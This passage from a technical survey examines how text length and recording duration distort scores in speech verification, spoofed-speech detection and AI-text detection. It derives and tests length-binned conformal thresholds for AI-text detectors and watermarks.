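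Malinin and Gales noticed that the model was copying the French words into its output with high confidence. They suggest that a longer sentence is more likely to contain a token that fails to copy, and that the models disagree sharply at that token. Summing the token scores preserves this spike, while averaging dilutes it across the confidently copied tokens, even though nobody was trying to hide it.

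The explanation is plausible, but the AUROC figures don't establish it. A vocabulary built for English and German may split French words into more pieces, which would make the copied outputs longer and raise the raw sum for that reason alone. Comparing the lengths of the French and English outputs would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Duration in speaker verification

A speaker verification system decides whether an enrolment recording and a test recording come from the same speaker. It turns each recording into a fixed-size vector and scores the pair. Ideally the score is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the two vectors are if they come from one speaker than if they come from two.

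Speaker vectors have the same number of dimensions however long the recording is, but duration still affects their values. Hasan, Saeidi and colleagues (2013) found that shorter recordings contain fewer distinct speech sounds, and that the magnitude of the i-vector, the standard speaker vector of the time, shrinks towards zero as recordings get shorter. They treated the effect of duration as noise added to the vector.

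Cumani and Sarni (2021), in *A Generative Model for Duration-Dependent Score Calibration*, worked out what such noise does to the scores. In their model a vector is the sum of a part that belongs to the speaker and a part that varies between recordings of the same speaker. The variance of the second part depends on the duration D:

w(D) = w₀ + ψ / (D + η)

Here w₀ is the variation that remains no matter how long the recording is, and the researchers fit ψ and η to a set of calibration scores.

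Suppose the vectors have 100 independent components, and the scoring formula assumes that the speaker part and the noise each have a variance of 1. A short test recording doubles its noise variance to 2, while the enrolment recording stays at 1. Cumani and Sarni's formulas then give these scores:

| | Long test recording | Short test recording |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker, mean (standard deviation) | 14.4 (5.0) | 6.1 (6.6) |
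| Different speakers, mean (standard deviation) | −18.9 (7.5) | −27.3 (9.2) |
| Same-speaker pairs rejected at a threshold of 0 | about 0.2% | about 18% |

Both means fall by 8.3. A lower threshold for short recordings would correct for this shift. But both distributions also get wider while the distance between their means stays the same, so they overlap more, and no threshold can remove the added overlap.

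Calibration is the step that converts raw scores into log-likelihood ratios. The ordinary version fits a scale and an offset by logistic regression. It leaves the ranking of pairs unchanged, so it can't correct for duration. Mandasari, Saeidi and colleagues (2013), in *Quality Measure Functions for Calibration of Speaker Recognition Systems*, proposed adding functions of duration to the formula. With the logarithms of the two durations, for example, it becomes

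calibrated score = w_s · s + w_1 · log(enrolment duration) + w_2 · log(test duration) + b

*The IDLAB VoxSRC-20 Submission* (2020) points out that comparing the corrected score with a fixed threshold is the same as comparing the raw score s with a threshold that depends on duration. The correction can be very simple. *The Intelligent Voice 2016 Speaker Recognition System* (2016) subtracted 0.2√t from the score, where t is the length of the test recording in seconds. This lowers the score of a 4-second recording by 0.4 and that of a 100-second recording by 2.0.

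Cumani and Sarni tested duration-dependent calibration on a 2019 speaker recognition evaluation. It lowered the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent) from 5.2% to 4.8%, from 5.0% to 4.6% and from 4.0% to 3.7% for three scoring methods. Their own model and a logistic regression with duration terms gave the same equal error rates. The evaluation's official cost, which depends on decisions at fixed thresholds, changed little. With their model, it went from 0.418 to 0.419 for one scoring method and from 0.362 to 0.357 for another. With logistic regression, it worsened in one case, from 0.360 to 0.374.

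The form of the correction also matters. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) compared several ways of encoding duration. Sorting recordings into duration bins was the only encoding that helped on one group of datasets, where the gain was modest, but it made results worse on the development sets. This looks like the usual risk of fitting a separate correction to each bin, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

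Recent systems still use duration terms. *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (2026) calibrates with the logarithms of both durations, the magnitudes of the vectors and the level of background noise. *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification* (2026) adjusts other calibration inputs for uncertainty but keeps its duration measures unchanged. In *DAME*, Jung, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead changed the vectors, which can add speaker information that calibration alone cannot. They trained nested vectors whose first few dimensions capture the speaker information available in a short recording and whose later dimensions add detail from longer ones. This lowered the equal error rate on one-second recordings and maintained accuracy on full-length ones.

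### Silence in spoofed-speech detection

Speaker verification systems were built to reject other people's voices, so they need a separate detector for synthetic copies of the right person's voice. For years researchers trained and compared such detectors on ASVspoof 2019, a public dataset of genuine and spoofed recordings. The spoofed ones come from text-to-speech systems and from voice conversion systems, which make one person's recording sound like somebody else.

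*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that the genuine recordings had much longer silences at the start and end than many of the spoofed ones. Developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim silence from their training data, so the systems produce speech without it. Silence duration was therefore a confound, correlated with the label because of how the recordings were made.

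A small network trained only on the duration of each recording's opening silence reached an equal error rate of 15.1% on the evaluation set, where guessing gives 50%. It did worse on the development set, at 31.1%, because fewer of the spoofing methods there had unusually short silences. The experiment shows that the cue is available in the data, but not whether a detector given the whole recording relies on it.

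They therefore trimmed the silence at both ends and trained several full detectors again:

| Detector | Equal error rate with silence (%) | Equal error rate with silence trimmed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9 | 27.2 |
| CNN | 7.5 | 26.3 |
| LSTM | 8.3 | 27.3 |
| RawNet2 | 3.6 | 15.5 |

With silence trimmed, the first three detectors did worse than the network given only the duration of the silence. On the development set, which uses the same spoofing methods as the training data, their error rates stayed between 0.7% and 8.8%. So they could still recognise familiar kinds of synthesis, but had relied heavily on silence to detect unfamiliar ones.

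Müller and colleagues also trained an LSTM detector on the original recordings and trimmed the silence from only the evaluation recordings. Its error rate rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. This is more direct evidence that a detector trained in the ordinary way depends on silence, but part of the rise could come from testing it on recordings unlike any it had trained on. Trimming also removes background noise and traces of the microphone, which can be legitimate evidence that a recording is genuine because a synthesiser may imitate them badly.

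### Duration or content, by type of synthesis

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, separated the amount of silence from its content. They scored each recording only by the proportion of it that was silent, including pauses in the middle. On the evaluation set, this score had an overall equal error rate of 18.2%, but the rate was between 0.2% and 7.9% for the ten text-to-speech methods and between 46% and 47%, close to chance, for the three voice conversion methods. Voice conversion starts from a real recording and keeps its pauses.

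They then removed all silence, pauses included. For SENet, one of their three detectors, the equal error rates were:

| Training speech | Test speech | Text-to-speech methods (%) | Voice conversion methods (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With silence | With silence | 0.1–1.8 | 1.2–2.5 | 1.1 |
| With silence | Without silence | 9.6–54.9 | 5.1–9.9 | 25.5 |
| Without silence | Without silence | 3.1–42.5 | 2.4–4.5 | 20.1 |

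After retraining, error rates for voice conversion fell most of the way back to their original levels, but many text-to-speech methods remained hard to detect. Cutting out every pause also damages the rhythm of speech and leaves abrupt joins, so some of the increase in error may come from the cutting. With a coarser silence detector that left more silence in, the retrained SENet's overall error rate was 8.7% instead of 20.1%.

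Masking avoids the joins because it keeps every frame in place. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the silent frames with zeros, which preserves the duration and position of each silence but deletes its content, SENet's overall error rate rose from 1.1% to 3.4%. It rose most on the three voice conversion methods, from 1.5% to 9.6% on one of them. When they masked the speech and left only the silences, SENet still achieved an error rate of 6.2% overall, and between 6.2% and 19.8% on voice conversion. Silence therefore contains real evidence of voice conversion, and a developer who deletes all silence to remove the duration confound also loses that evidence.

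Masking the content during training sometimes helped on other data. On a more varied 2021 dataset, it lowered the error rates of all three detectors by 3.5% to 9.1% in relative terms. Zhang and colleagues also found that added silence could mislead detectors, as expected when a forger can control the cue.

### The test on frozen representations

Many current detectors start from a large speech model pretrained on unlabelled recordings. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (November 2026) asked whether silence still mattered when that model stayed fixed. They trained a small classifier on the output of each of the 12 layers of WavLM Base.

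They first confirmed that the cue was present. In the ASVspoof evaluation set, the median opening silence was 0.77 seconds for genuine recordings and 0.05 for spoofed ones, and a classifier that used only silence measurements reached an equal error rate of 18.8%. The difference was reversed in In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures, where the medians were 0.00 seconds for genuine recordings and 0.24 for fakes. Silence-only classifiers trained on ASVspoof had equal error rates between 49% and 58% there, which is chance or worse.

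They trained and tested in all four combinations of original and trimmed audio. For layer 4, which had the lowest In-the-Wild error, one version of the classifier gave these equal error rates:

| Training audio | Test audio | ASVspoof 2019 (%) | In-the-Wild (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1.5 | 18.3 |
| Original | Trimmed | 7.8 | 17.6 |
| Trimmed | Original | 5.4 | 16.9 |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 6.0 | 15.1 |

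The third row adds a classifier trained on trimmed audio to the earlier experiments. If trimming simply damaged the test recordings, this classifier should also do worse on them than on the originals. Its error rate rose only from 5.4% on the originals to 6.0% on the trimmed recordings, while that of the classifier trained on original audio rose from 1.5% to 7.8%. Across all layers, trimming the test recordings raised error rates by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points for classifiers trained with silence and by 0.1 to 4.1 for those trained without it.

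On In-the-Wild, trimming everything seemed to help, but for layer 4 the 95% interval for the change ran from a fall of 6.5 points to a rise of 0.3. The dataset has only 54 speakers in each class, too few to establish whether trimming helps.

The results for each spoofing method agreed with those of Zhang and colleagues. Trimming raised the error rate on one text-to-speech method by 16.7 to 24.3 points and slightly improved detection of one voice conversion method.

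Silence had also affected which layers looked useful. Layer 1's error rate rose from 3.2% to 16.0% and its rank fell from sixth to last, although layer 5 remained the best on ASVspoof. Ranking the layers on the original recordings would therefore partly rank them by how well they picked up silence.

The main experiment trimmed opening and closing frames more than 40 decibels below the loudest frame. Classifiers that used only the remaining silence still had error rates between 32% and 36% on ASVspoof, so some of the cue had survived. Stricter trimming removed more of the cue, but the strictest setting shortened genuine recordings by a median of 54%, and some of what it removed may have been quiet speech.

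Elabid and Arar also found that software can introduce a length effect. Programs often add zeros to short recordings so that all recordings in a batch have the same length. WavLM Base normalises its early features over the whole input, including the zeros, so the zeros change the representation of the speech itself. At layer 4 the average change was 31% of the features' magnitude, and the standard mask for ignoring added zeros only reduced it to 15%. However, a classifier given only the number of added zeros did little better than chance, with error rates of 42% to 49%, and avoiding the zeros did not consistently improve detection.

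A linear model could predict a recording's length from any layer, explaining at least 88% of the variance in length. Finding length in a representation is therefore weak evidence that a detector uses it.

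## Setting thresholds by length in AI-text detection

Most published tests of AI-text detectors use passages of several hundred tokens, but people also run the detectors on shorter text such as exam answers, product reviews and chat messages, often with a threshold chosen on long text. The effect on the false-positive rate depends on how the detector computes its score. On short text, the rate rises for one common detector and falls for another.

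### What the common detectors compute

The simplest score, called log-likelihood in papers on detection, is the mean log-probability of a text's tokens under a language model. Language models mostly generate tokens to which other language models also assign high probability, so a high mean suggests machine text. Log-rank replaces each token's probability with its rank in the model's predictions, ordered from most to least probable. The top prediction has rank 1, whose natural logarithm is 0, and the tenth has rank 10, whose logarithm is about 2.3. The score is the negative mean of these logarithms, so higher values again suggest machine text. Both scores are means over tokens, so their spread shrinks as texts get longer.

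Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, compare each token with the alternatives the model had at that point. Their score, the conditional probability curvature, is

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here log p(x) is the summed log-probability of the text. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that this sum would have if the model redrew every token at random from its own predictions, each time given the original text before it. In the experiments, human texts scored close to 0 and machine texts typically around 3.

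Because this score is divided by σ, length affects it differently for machine and human text. If the log-probability of each machine token exceeds that of a redrawn token by δ on average, the numerator grows as nδ. The redraws are independent, so σ grows only as √n, and d therefore grows as √n too. A machine text that scores 3 at 200 tokens would score about 1.5 at 50. A human text with δ near zero scores near zero at any length, with roughly the same spread. Shortening a text should therefore reduce this detector's recall but leave its false-positive rate roughly unchanged.

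Binoculars, the two-model detector that Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) present in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, divides one mean by another:

B = mean surprisal of the text under one model / mean surprisal of one model's predictions under the other

The denominator of B adjusts for subjects that would make any text surprising. For example, GPT-4 wrote a paragraph about a capybara astrophysicist whose perplexity was well above the average for human text, because the words are hard to predict for a model without the prompt. The denominator was also high, so B was 0.73. Low values suggest machine text, and this one is below the threshold of 0.901 that Hans and colleagues set.

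The human passages in Janga and Zhan's tests had an average score of 0.899. If the two implementations use the same scale, the published threshold would have flagged about half of those passages. The scales more likely differ slightly, but either way it would be unwise to use the published threshold without checking it on local human text.

### Watermarks: a known null distribution and uneven recall

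A developer who controls the generator can plant the evidence. In the scheme of Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, the preceding token seeds a random split of the vocabulary. A share γ of it becomes the "green list", and the generator gets a small push towards green tokens. A detector that knows the rule needs no language model. It counts the green tokens g among T tokens and computes

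z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Someone who doesn't know which tokens are green picks them at rate γ by chance, so the null distribution comes from theory instead of a sample of human writing. A threshold of z = 4 gives a nominal false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000 at every length.

Recall is much less stable. Suppose γ is 25% and a weakly watermarked text has 40% green tokens. The last two rows below use the exact binomial distribution.

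| | 25 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Green tokens expected without a watermark | 6.25 | 50 |
| Green tokens found | 10 | 80 |
| z | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| Chance that unmarked text passes z = 4 | 0.02% | 0.006% |
| Chance that text with a 40% green rate passes z = 4 | 3% | 79% |

The strength of the watermark is the same in both columns, but z grows as √T, just as Fast-DetectGPT's score does.

The actual false-positive rate also changes with length, because the normal approximation behind "3 in 100,000" underestimates the upper-tail probability, by a factor of about seven at 25 tokens and two at 200. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports measured false-positive rates for the z-test that are consistently above the theoretical ones. This is easy to fix because the number of green tokens in unmarked text follows a binomial distribution.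 *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) describes a test that computes its p-value from that distribution.

Repetition also violates the theory's assumptions. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name gains a green token every time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each word pair only once, so that the length T is the number of distinct pairs.

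Recall depends on how predictable a text is as well as on its length. In one experiment with γ at 50%, z passed 4 for 98.4% of 200-token watermarked texts. The misses were mostly texts in which the model had little choice of words, such as passages it had memorised. The detector caught every text outside the most predictable quarter.

Solving the formula for T gives the length at which a text with a green share q is expected to reach a threshold z:

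T = z²γ(1 − γ) / (q − γ)²

The text with 40% green tokens needs to be 134 tokens long to reach a threshold of 4. If editing halves its excess over the 25% baseline, leaving 32.5% green, it needs 534. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) uses an equivalent formula to argue that paraphrasing usually doesn't destroy a watermark but increases the amount of text needed to detect it. A short text may therefore go undetected after paraphrasing.

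### How a fixed threshold drifts

For the other detectors an operator has to estimate the null distribution from human writing. Janga and Zhan work out what happens when a threshold from texts of n₀ tokens meets texts of n tokens. Assume that the score is a mean, that human texts have the same average score μ at every length, and that the standard deviation of the score is σ/√(ρn), where ρ is again the fraction of tokens that count as independent. A threshold with a false-positive rate of α at length n₀ is

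τ = μ + z_α · σ/√(ρn₀)

where z_α is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share α of a normal distribution above it. At length n, the distance from μ to τ is a different number of standard deviations, namely z_α√(n/n₀). The false-positive rate is therefore

1 − Φ(z_α √(n/n₀))

with Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Both σ and ρ have cancelled, so the operator doesn't need to know how variable or how dependent the tokens are.

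For a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, z_α is 2.33. On texts half as long as the calibration texts, the same threshold is only 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, and the false-positive rate rises to 5.0%. At a quarter of the calibration length, the distance is 1.16 standard deviations and the rate is 12.2%. At twice the calibration length, the rate falls to 0.05%, so the threshold is stricter than necessary and recall is lower.

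If the human average moves with length, the bracket gains a second term:

√(ρn) · (μ(n₀) − μ(n)) / σ

When short human texts score lower than long ones, this term is positive and pushes the false-positive rate back down.

Janga and Zhan tested both cases on Wikipedia articles, news and product reviews, cut to between 10 and 200 tokens. They set one threshold per detector at 200 tokens, for a nominal 5%, and applied it to held-out human text of every length:

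| Tokens | Log-likelihood (%) | Log-rank (%) | Binoculars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 29.4 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 24.0 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 19.1 |
| 200 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

Binoculars fits the simple formula because its average score on human text doesn't change with length. The formula gives 36% at 10 tokens, somewhat above the measured 29.4%. A normal curve fitted to the measured scores gives 29%, which suggests that the spread grew about threefold between 200 and 10 tokens, less than the 4.5-fold growth the square-root law implies.

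The 19.1% at 100 tokens is harder to explain, since the formula gives 12%. The 200-token sample has few news articles, which may explain part of the gap.

Log-likelihood has no denominator to cancel the effect of missing context, so short human texts score lower than long ones. The 200-token threshold is about −2.77, and the average 10-token human text scored −5.48, two standard deviations below it. If scores followed a normal curve, about 2.5% of 10-token human texts would be false positives, but the measured rate was 1.0%.

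A low false-positive rate of this kind comes with low recall, because most short machine texts don't reach the threshold either. The opposite drift can keep recall high on short texts while raising the false-positive rate, so an evaluator who checks only recall can wrongly conclude that the detector works on them. Janga and Zhan simulated this case with a stable average score for human texts and a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate at 200 tokens. Recall was 52.5% at 10 tokens and about 60% at 200, but the threshold also flagged 29.5% of the 10-token human texts. After recalibration to a 1% false-positive rate, recall at 10 tokens was 4.3%.

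### How many tokens a detector needs

Recalibration can fix the false-positive rate, but it can't add evidence to the text. For a target recall, Janga and Zhan derive the minimum length

n* = (1/ρ) · ((z_α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀))²

where σ₀ and μ₀ describe the token scores of human text, σ₁ and μ₁ those of machine text, and z_β is 0.84 for a recall of 80%. The threshold has to be z_α standard deviations above the human average and z_β below the machine average. Both standard deviations shrink as the text grows and the gap between the averages stays put, so at some length everything fits.

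The number of tokens a detector needs is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between human and machine token scores, so halving the gap quadruples the text required. The target false-positive rate has a smaller but not trivial effect. If human and machine scores have equal spreads, then compared with a 5% false-positive rate, 80% recall takes 1.6 times as many tokens at 1% and 3.4 times as many at the 0.01% that Hans and colleagues use.

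The watermark test is a special case of this formula. For text with 40% green tokens, the formula gives a minimum length of about 204 tokens, compared with the earlier figure of 134. At 134 tokens the expected z is about 4, which is the threshold, so roughly half of such texts score below it.

On simulated scores that satisfy the assumptions, the formula gave 298 tokens for 80% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The shortest simulated length that reached 80% was 300. This comparison checks only the algebra and does not test real detectors.

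For real log-likelihood scores, with a 5% false-positive rate, the averages and spreads at 200 tokens imply a minimum length of about 1,100 tokens, while those at 10 tokens imply about 6,000. The estimates differ because the formula assumes a constant gap between the human and machine averages, but the gap was 0.13 at 10 tokens and 0.46 at 200. The 1,100 estimate is too high if the gap keeps widening beyond 200 tokens, and too low if passages differ in ways that more text doesn't average out. The experiments included no passages longer than 200 tokens, so the estimate supports little more than "probably more than a few hundred tokens."

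### Calibrating within length bins

The remedy is to compare each text only with human texts of similar length. The procedure is short:

1. Divide the range of lengths into bins before looking at the text that needs a verdict.
2. For each bin, score m human texts that played no part in building the detector.
3. For a new text in that bin, count the calibration texts that score at least as high, and compute p = (1 + count) / (m + 1).
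4. Flag the text if p is no greater than the target rate α.

With 999 calibration texts and a target of 1%, step 4 flags a new text only if at most nine calibration texts score at least as high. If the new text is human-written and comes from the same source as the calibration texts, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten and getting flagged.

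This is conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn a ranking against held-out examples into an error guarantee. It doesn't require normally distributed scores, which helps because Binoculars' scores for human text are skewed. A 5% threshold from a fitted normal curve would have flagged only 1.1% to 3.2% of Janga and Zhan's human texts, giving lower recall than a threshold that actually flagged 5%.

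With m calibration texts in a bin, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so each bin needs at least 99 texts for a 1% target and at least 9,999 for a 0.01% target.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, brought this method to AI-text detection under the name multiscaled conformal prediction. Janga and Zhan credit them with the binned calibration and claim the drift and minimum-length formulas and a rule for abstaining as their own. Zhu and colleagues used bins for a different reason, having found that an ordinary conformal threshold bounded the false-positive rate but missed most machine texts, and that scores correlated strongly with length.

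They tested seven detectors on up to four datasets, with 5,000 human calibration texts from each. Measured false-positive rates stayed within every target between 0.5% and 20%. Compared with the same method using a single threshold for all lengths, length bins raised Binoculars' recall at a 0.5% target from 24.1% to 73.3% on the MAGE dataset, and from 73.6% to 84.3% on their own dataset, RealDet. Fast-DetectGPT's recall on RealDet rose from 51.7% to 69.3% at the same target.

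Setting thresholds by length gives a stricter guarantee and also higher recall. With a single threshold, the lengths at which human texts score highest account for nearly all the permitted false positives, so the threshold is needlessly strict for every other length. The recall gains were much smaller at false-positive targets of 5% and above.

Janga and Zhan used a separate threshold for each of six lengths and a target of 5%. They divided the documents into calibration and test sets at random 300 times. For every detector at every length, the average false-positive rate was between 4.9% and 5.0%. They report recall for one of the divisions:

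| Tokens | Log-likelihood (%) | Log-rank (%) | Binoculars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 10.5 |
| 50 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 21.6 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 21.1 | 29.3 |
| 200 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 59.1 |

At 10 tokens, calibration worked as intended, but the log-likelihood detector was useless because it flagged a smaller share of machine texts (3.7%) than of human texts (4.8%).

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one. In the 300 divisions, the realised false-positive rate typically ranged from about 3.5% to 6.7%. The rate varies more with smaller calibration sets. For Binoculars at 50 tokens, it ranged from 1.9% to 10.2% with sets of 100 human texts, and from 4.0% to 5.7% with sets of 1,500.

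### Why wide bins fail

Since calibration texts are scarce, an operator will be tempted to use a few wide bins. Zhu and colleagues' default width is 100 tokens. Janga and Zhan didn't run their software, but imitated its first bin by pooling human texts of 10 to 100 tokens under one threshold. The false-positive rates at a nominal 5% were:

| Tokens | Log-likelihood (%) | Binoculars (%) |
|---|---|---|
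| 10 | 2.1 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| 30 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

Both columns average a little under 5%, so the guarantee held for the bin as a whole, but it does not cover each length within the bin. Someone who writes ten-token messages would face twice the advertised rate from Binoculars, and someone whose messages are a hundred tokens long would face more than one and a half times the advertised rate from log-likelihood.

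The drift formula suggests that bins should be narrow for short texts and can be wider for long ones, because the change in the false-positive rate across a bin depends on the ratio between its longest and shortest texts. If the human average is stable and the threshold gives a 5% false-positive rate at the upper end of a bin, the rate at the lower end would be 7.7% for a bin from 300 to 400 tokens and 30% for a bin from 10 to 100. Zhu and colleagues found that detection performance varied with bin width, and they list more flexible bins as future work.

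Another way to avoid wide bins is to calibrate each text against the m human texts closest to it in length. Janga and Zhan describe this variant but didn't test it. They note that the formal guarantee no longer applies, because the choice of calibration texts depends on the text being tested.

### Abstaining, and what the guarantees cover

The calibrated detector can still miss nearly all machine texts in some length bins, so a verdict of "human" there would mean very little. Janga and Zhan therefore measure recall in each bin on a validation set of machine texts and compute a confidence interval. If the upper end of the interval is below a chosen floor, the system returns "insufficient evidence at this length" for every text in the bin.

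Abstaining by length bin preserves the false-positive guarantee because the decision depends on the bin, not on the text's score. Abstaining on texts with borderline scores could break the guarantee, because the remaining human texts would no longer be a representative sample.

With a minimum recall of 80%, the system abstained for all three detectors at every length. With a minimum of 50%, it gave verdicts only for Binoculars at 200 tokens, and with a minimum of 30%, it gave verdicts for all three detectors at 200 tokens. The rule is lenient, if anything, because the system abstains in a length bin only when recall there is clearly below the minimum.

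The false-positive guarantee, unlike the recall floor, applies to human texts drawn from the same mixture as the calibration set. It doesn't hold separately for each kind of text in that mixture. At 50 tokens, the pooled log-likelihood threshold flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news. The guarantee also doesn't extend to new kinds of writer, deliberate edits or texts that a person and a model wrote together. It covers one verdict per text, but a monitor that scores a growing conversation after every turn gives many.

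Whether a length bin meets the recall floor depends on which models wrote the validation texts. At 200 tokens, log-likelihood detected 61.1% of the passages from a Llama model and 11.5% of those from a Mistral model, so a bin that meets the floor on Llama's output might fall far below it on another model's.

### Tests on shortened texts

Other researchers who shortened texts mostly found that detectors lost power. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, Gehring and Paaßen (2025) shortened student essays from about 300 words to 250, 200, 150, 100 and 50, always cutting at the end of a sentence. AUROC fell for all four detectors, and so did recall at a 5% false-positive rate. Ghostbuster, a classifier that uses token probabilities as features, declined most. A fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier had the smallest relative loss and did best on the shortest essays, though still poorly. The task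 was hard even at full length, because Gehring and Paaßen counted human essays that a language model had corrected or rewritten as acceptable.

Bao and colleagues found that detection accuracy sometimes falls as passages get longer. Accuracy generally rose with length on stories by ChatGPT, but on stories by GPT-4, the trained classifiers got worse as passages grew, and DetectGPT, the predecessor of Fast-DetectGPT, got worse beyond 90 words. Fast-DetectGPT improved steadily on both sets of stories.

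AUROC can't reveal threshold drift because it uses no threshold. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate can't reveal it either, because it is computed at whichever threshold gives that rate. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set a threshold that flagged 1% of human documents of ordinary length, then applied it unchanged to texts of 50, 100 and 200 words. They also cut the human texts to the same lengths as the machine texts, so that a detector couldn't raise its AUROC just by telling short texts from long ones.

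Fast-DetectGPT's recall fell from 72% to 32% at 50 words, while its false-positive rate stayed at 1%. One would expect this from a score normalized by its standard deviation.

RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphrasing model, had a recall of 24% on ordinary documents and 74% on 50-word texts, but at the same threshold it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts. It was about 24 times as likely to flag a machine text as a human one on ordinary documents, but only 1.2 times as likely on 50-word texts. Judged by recall alone, RADAR would have ranked well ahead of Fast-DetectGPT on short text.

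Shill and Nandi describe Binoculars as stable at all lengths, which seems to conflict with Janga and Zhan's 16.7% false positive rate at 50 tokens. Part of the difference may come from the calibration texts, since Shill and Nandi's human documents could be as short as 30 words. If short documents supplied many of the highest human scores, the pooled threshold would already have been strict enough for them. The papers also measure length in different units, and 50 words is somewhat more text than 50 tokens.

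### Short texts in Kazakh and the cost in recall

Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested detectors on Kazakh text. The human passages predate ChatGPT's release, and most are 120 to 320 words long. The table shows the share of human passages that each detector flagged at full length and when cut to the first 50 words. Ozaman set the thresholds of the first six detectors for a 1% false-positive rate on full-length text and left the others at their defaults. The name in brackets is the model family that supplied the token probabilities.

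| Detector | Full length (%) | First 50 words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars (Gemma) | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Binoculars (Llama) | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Binoculars (Qwen) | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (Gemma) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (Llama) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (Qwen) | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| mDeBERTa, trained on Kazakh | 7.6 | 24.4 |
| XLM-R, trained on Kazakh | 9.9 | 21.1 |
| Fakespot, trained on English | 25.5 | 87.6 |
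| TMR, trained on English | 81.4 | 14.2 |

Binoculars drifted upwards with all three model families, as expected, but by less than half the roughly 11% that the drift formula gives for a cut from the median of 175 words to 50. Fast-DetectGPT was again more stable. Its rate didn't rise with three of the five models Ozaman tried, but it at least doubled with the other two.

No formula predicts how the trained classifiers' behaviour changes with length, and two of them changed in opposite directions. Fakespot flagged nearly every short passage, while TMR flagged most human passages at full length but far fewer short ones.

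For the Kazakh-trained classifiers, Ozaman attributes part of the effect to the training data. The machine texts in that data were shorter than the human ones (18.5% of machine texts were under 120 words, compared with 0.5% of human texts), so a classifier could learn to label short texts as machine-written. When Ozaman expanded the training set with output from two Kazakh-built models, one of which produced especially short texts, mDeBERTa's false-positive rate on 50-word passages rose to 82.2% at the default threshold.

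Classifiers built on explicit linguistic features have a similar weakness. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, found that the features that best separated human from machine text within a dataset were also the most susceptible to changes in length, format and subject. Some linguistic features, such as the ratio of distinct words to total words, depend on length by construction. This ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer and common words recur.

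Ozaman then fitted separate thresholds for short texts, using a version of mDeBERTa that had also been trained on shortened human passages. With the full-length threshold, this version flagged 3.6% of 50-word human excerpts and caught 94.2% of 50-word machine excerpts. The 50-word threshold reduced false positives to 1.3% but also reduced recall to 67.3%. On ordinary output from the models in the detector's training set, recall fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 98.7%.

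Sherkala, one of the two Kazakh-built models, naturally writes short texts, and recall on its texts fell more, from 69.3% to 61.3%. Some of this loss probably comes from the bins, because every text of 50 to 99 words gets the 50-word threshold, which is stricter than necessary for a 99-word text.

These thresholds are also calibrated on few texts. Ozaman used 391 human passages, and estimates that a nominal 1% threshold set on a sample this small has a true false-positive rate between 0.4% and 2.6%.

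Ozaman's released detector combines this classifier with Binoculars and keeps the length-specific thresholds. In the published tests, it flagged about 1% of human texts both at full length and at 50 words. It caught 85.2% of full-length machine passages from familiar models, but only 41.1% of the 50-word excerpts. Ozaman recommends that a deployed tool report each score with the error rate for texts of that length.

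## Testing how much of a score is only length

Setting thresholds by length controls the false-positive rate at each length, but it doesn't tell an operator whether the score separates the two kinds of sequence by anything other than length. An evaluator with labelled sequences can run six tests, roughly in order of effort:

1. Rank the sequences by length alone and compute the AUROC.
2. Correlate the score with length, separately among positive and negative cases.
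3. Sort the sequences into length bins, compute the score's AUROC inside each bin and average the results.
4. Predict the score from length by regression, subtract the prediction and compute the AUROC of the remainder.
5. Predict the label from length, add the score to that model and measure the gain in AUROC.
6. Add filler that can't change the label and check whether the score moves.

Two invented scores show how the first five differ. Suppose there are as many positive as negative cases, and the positives are longer by one standard deviation on average. Score A is a genuine signal that is higher for positives but unrelated to length within either class. Score B is length plus random noise. If everything follows a normal curve and the two scores have the same AUROC, the tests give:

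| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the score | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| AUROC of length alone | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Correlation with length within each class | 0 | 0.71 |
| AUROC inside very narrow length bins | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| AUROC after regressing out length | 0.65 | 0.50 |
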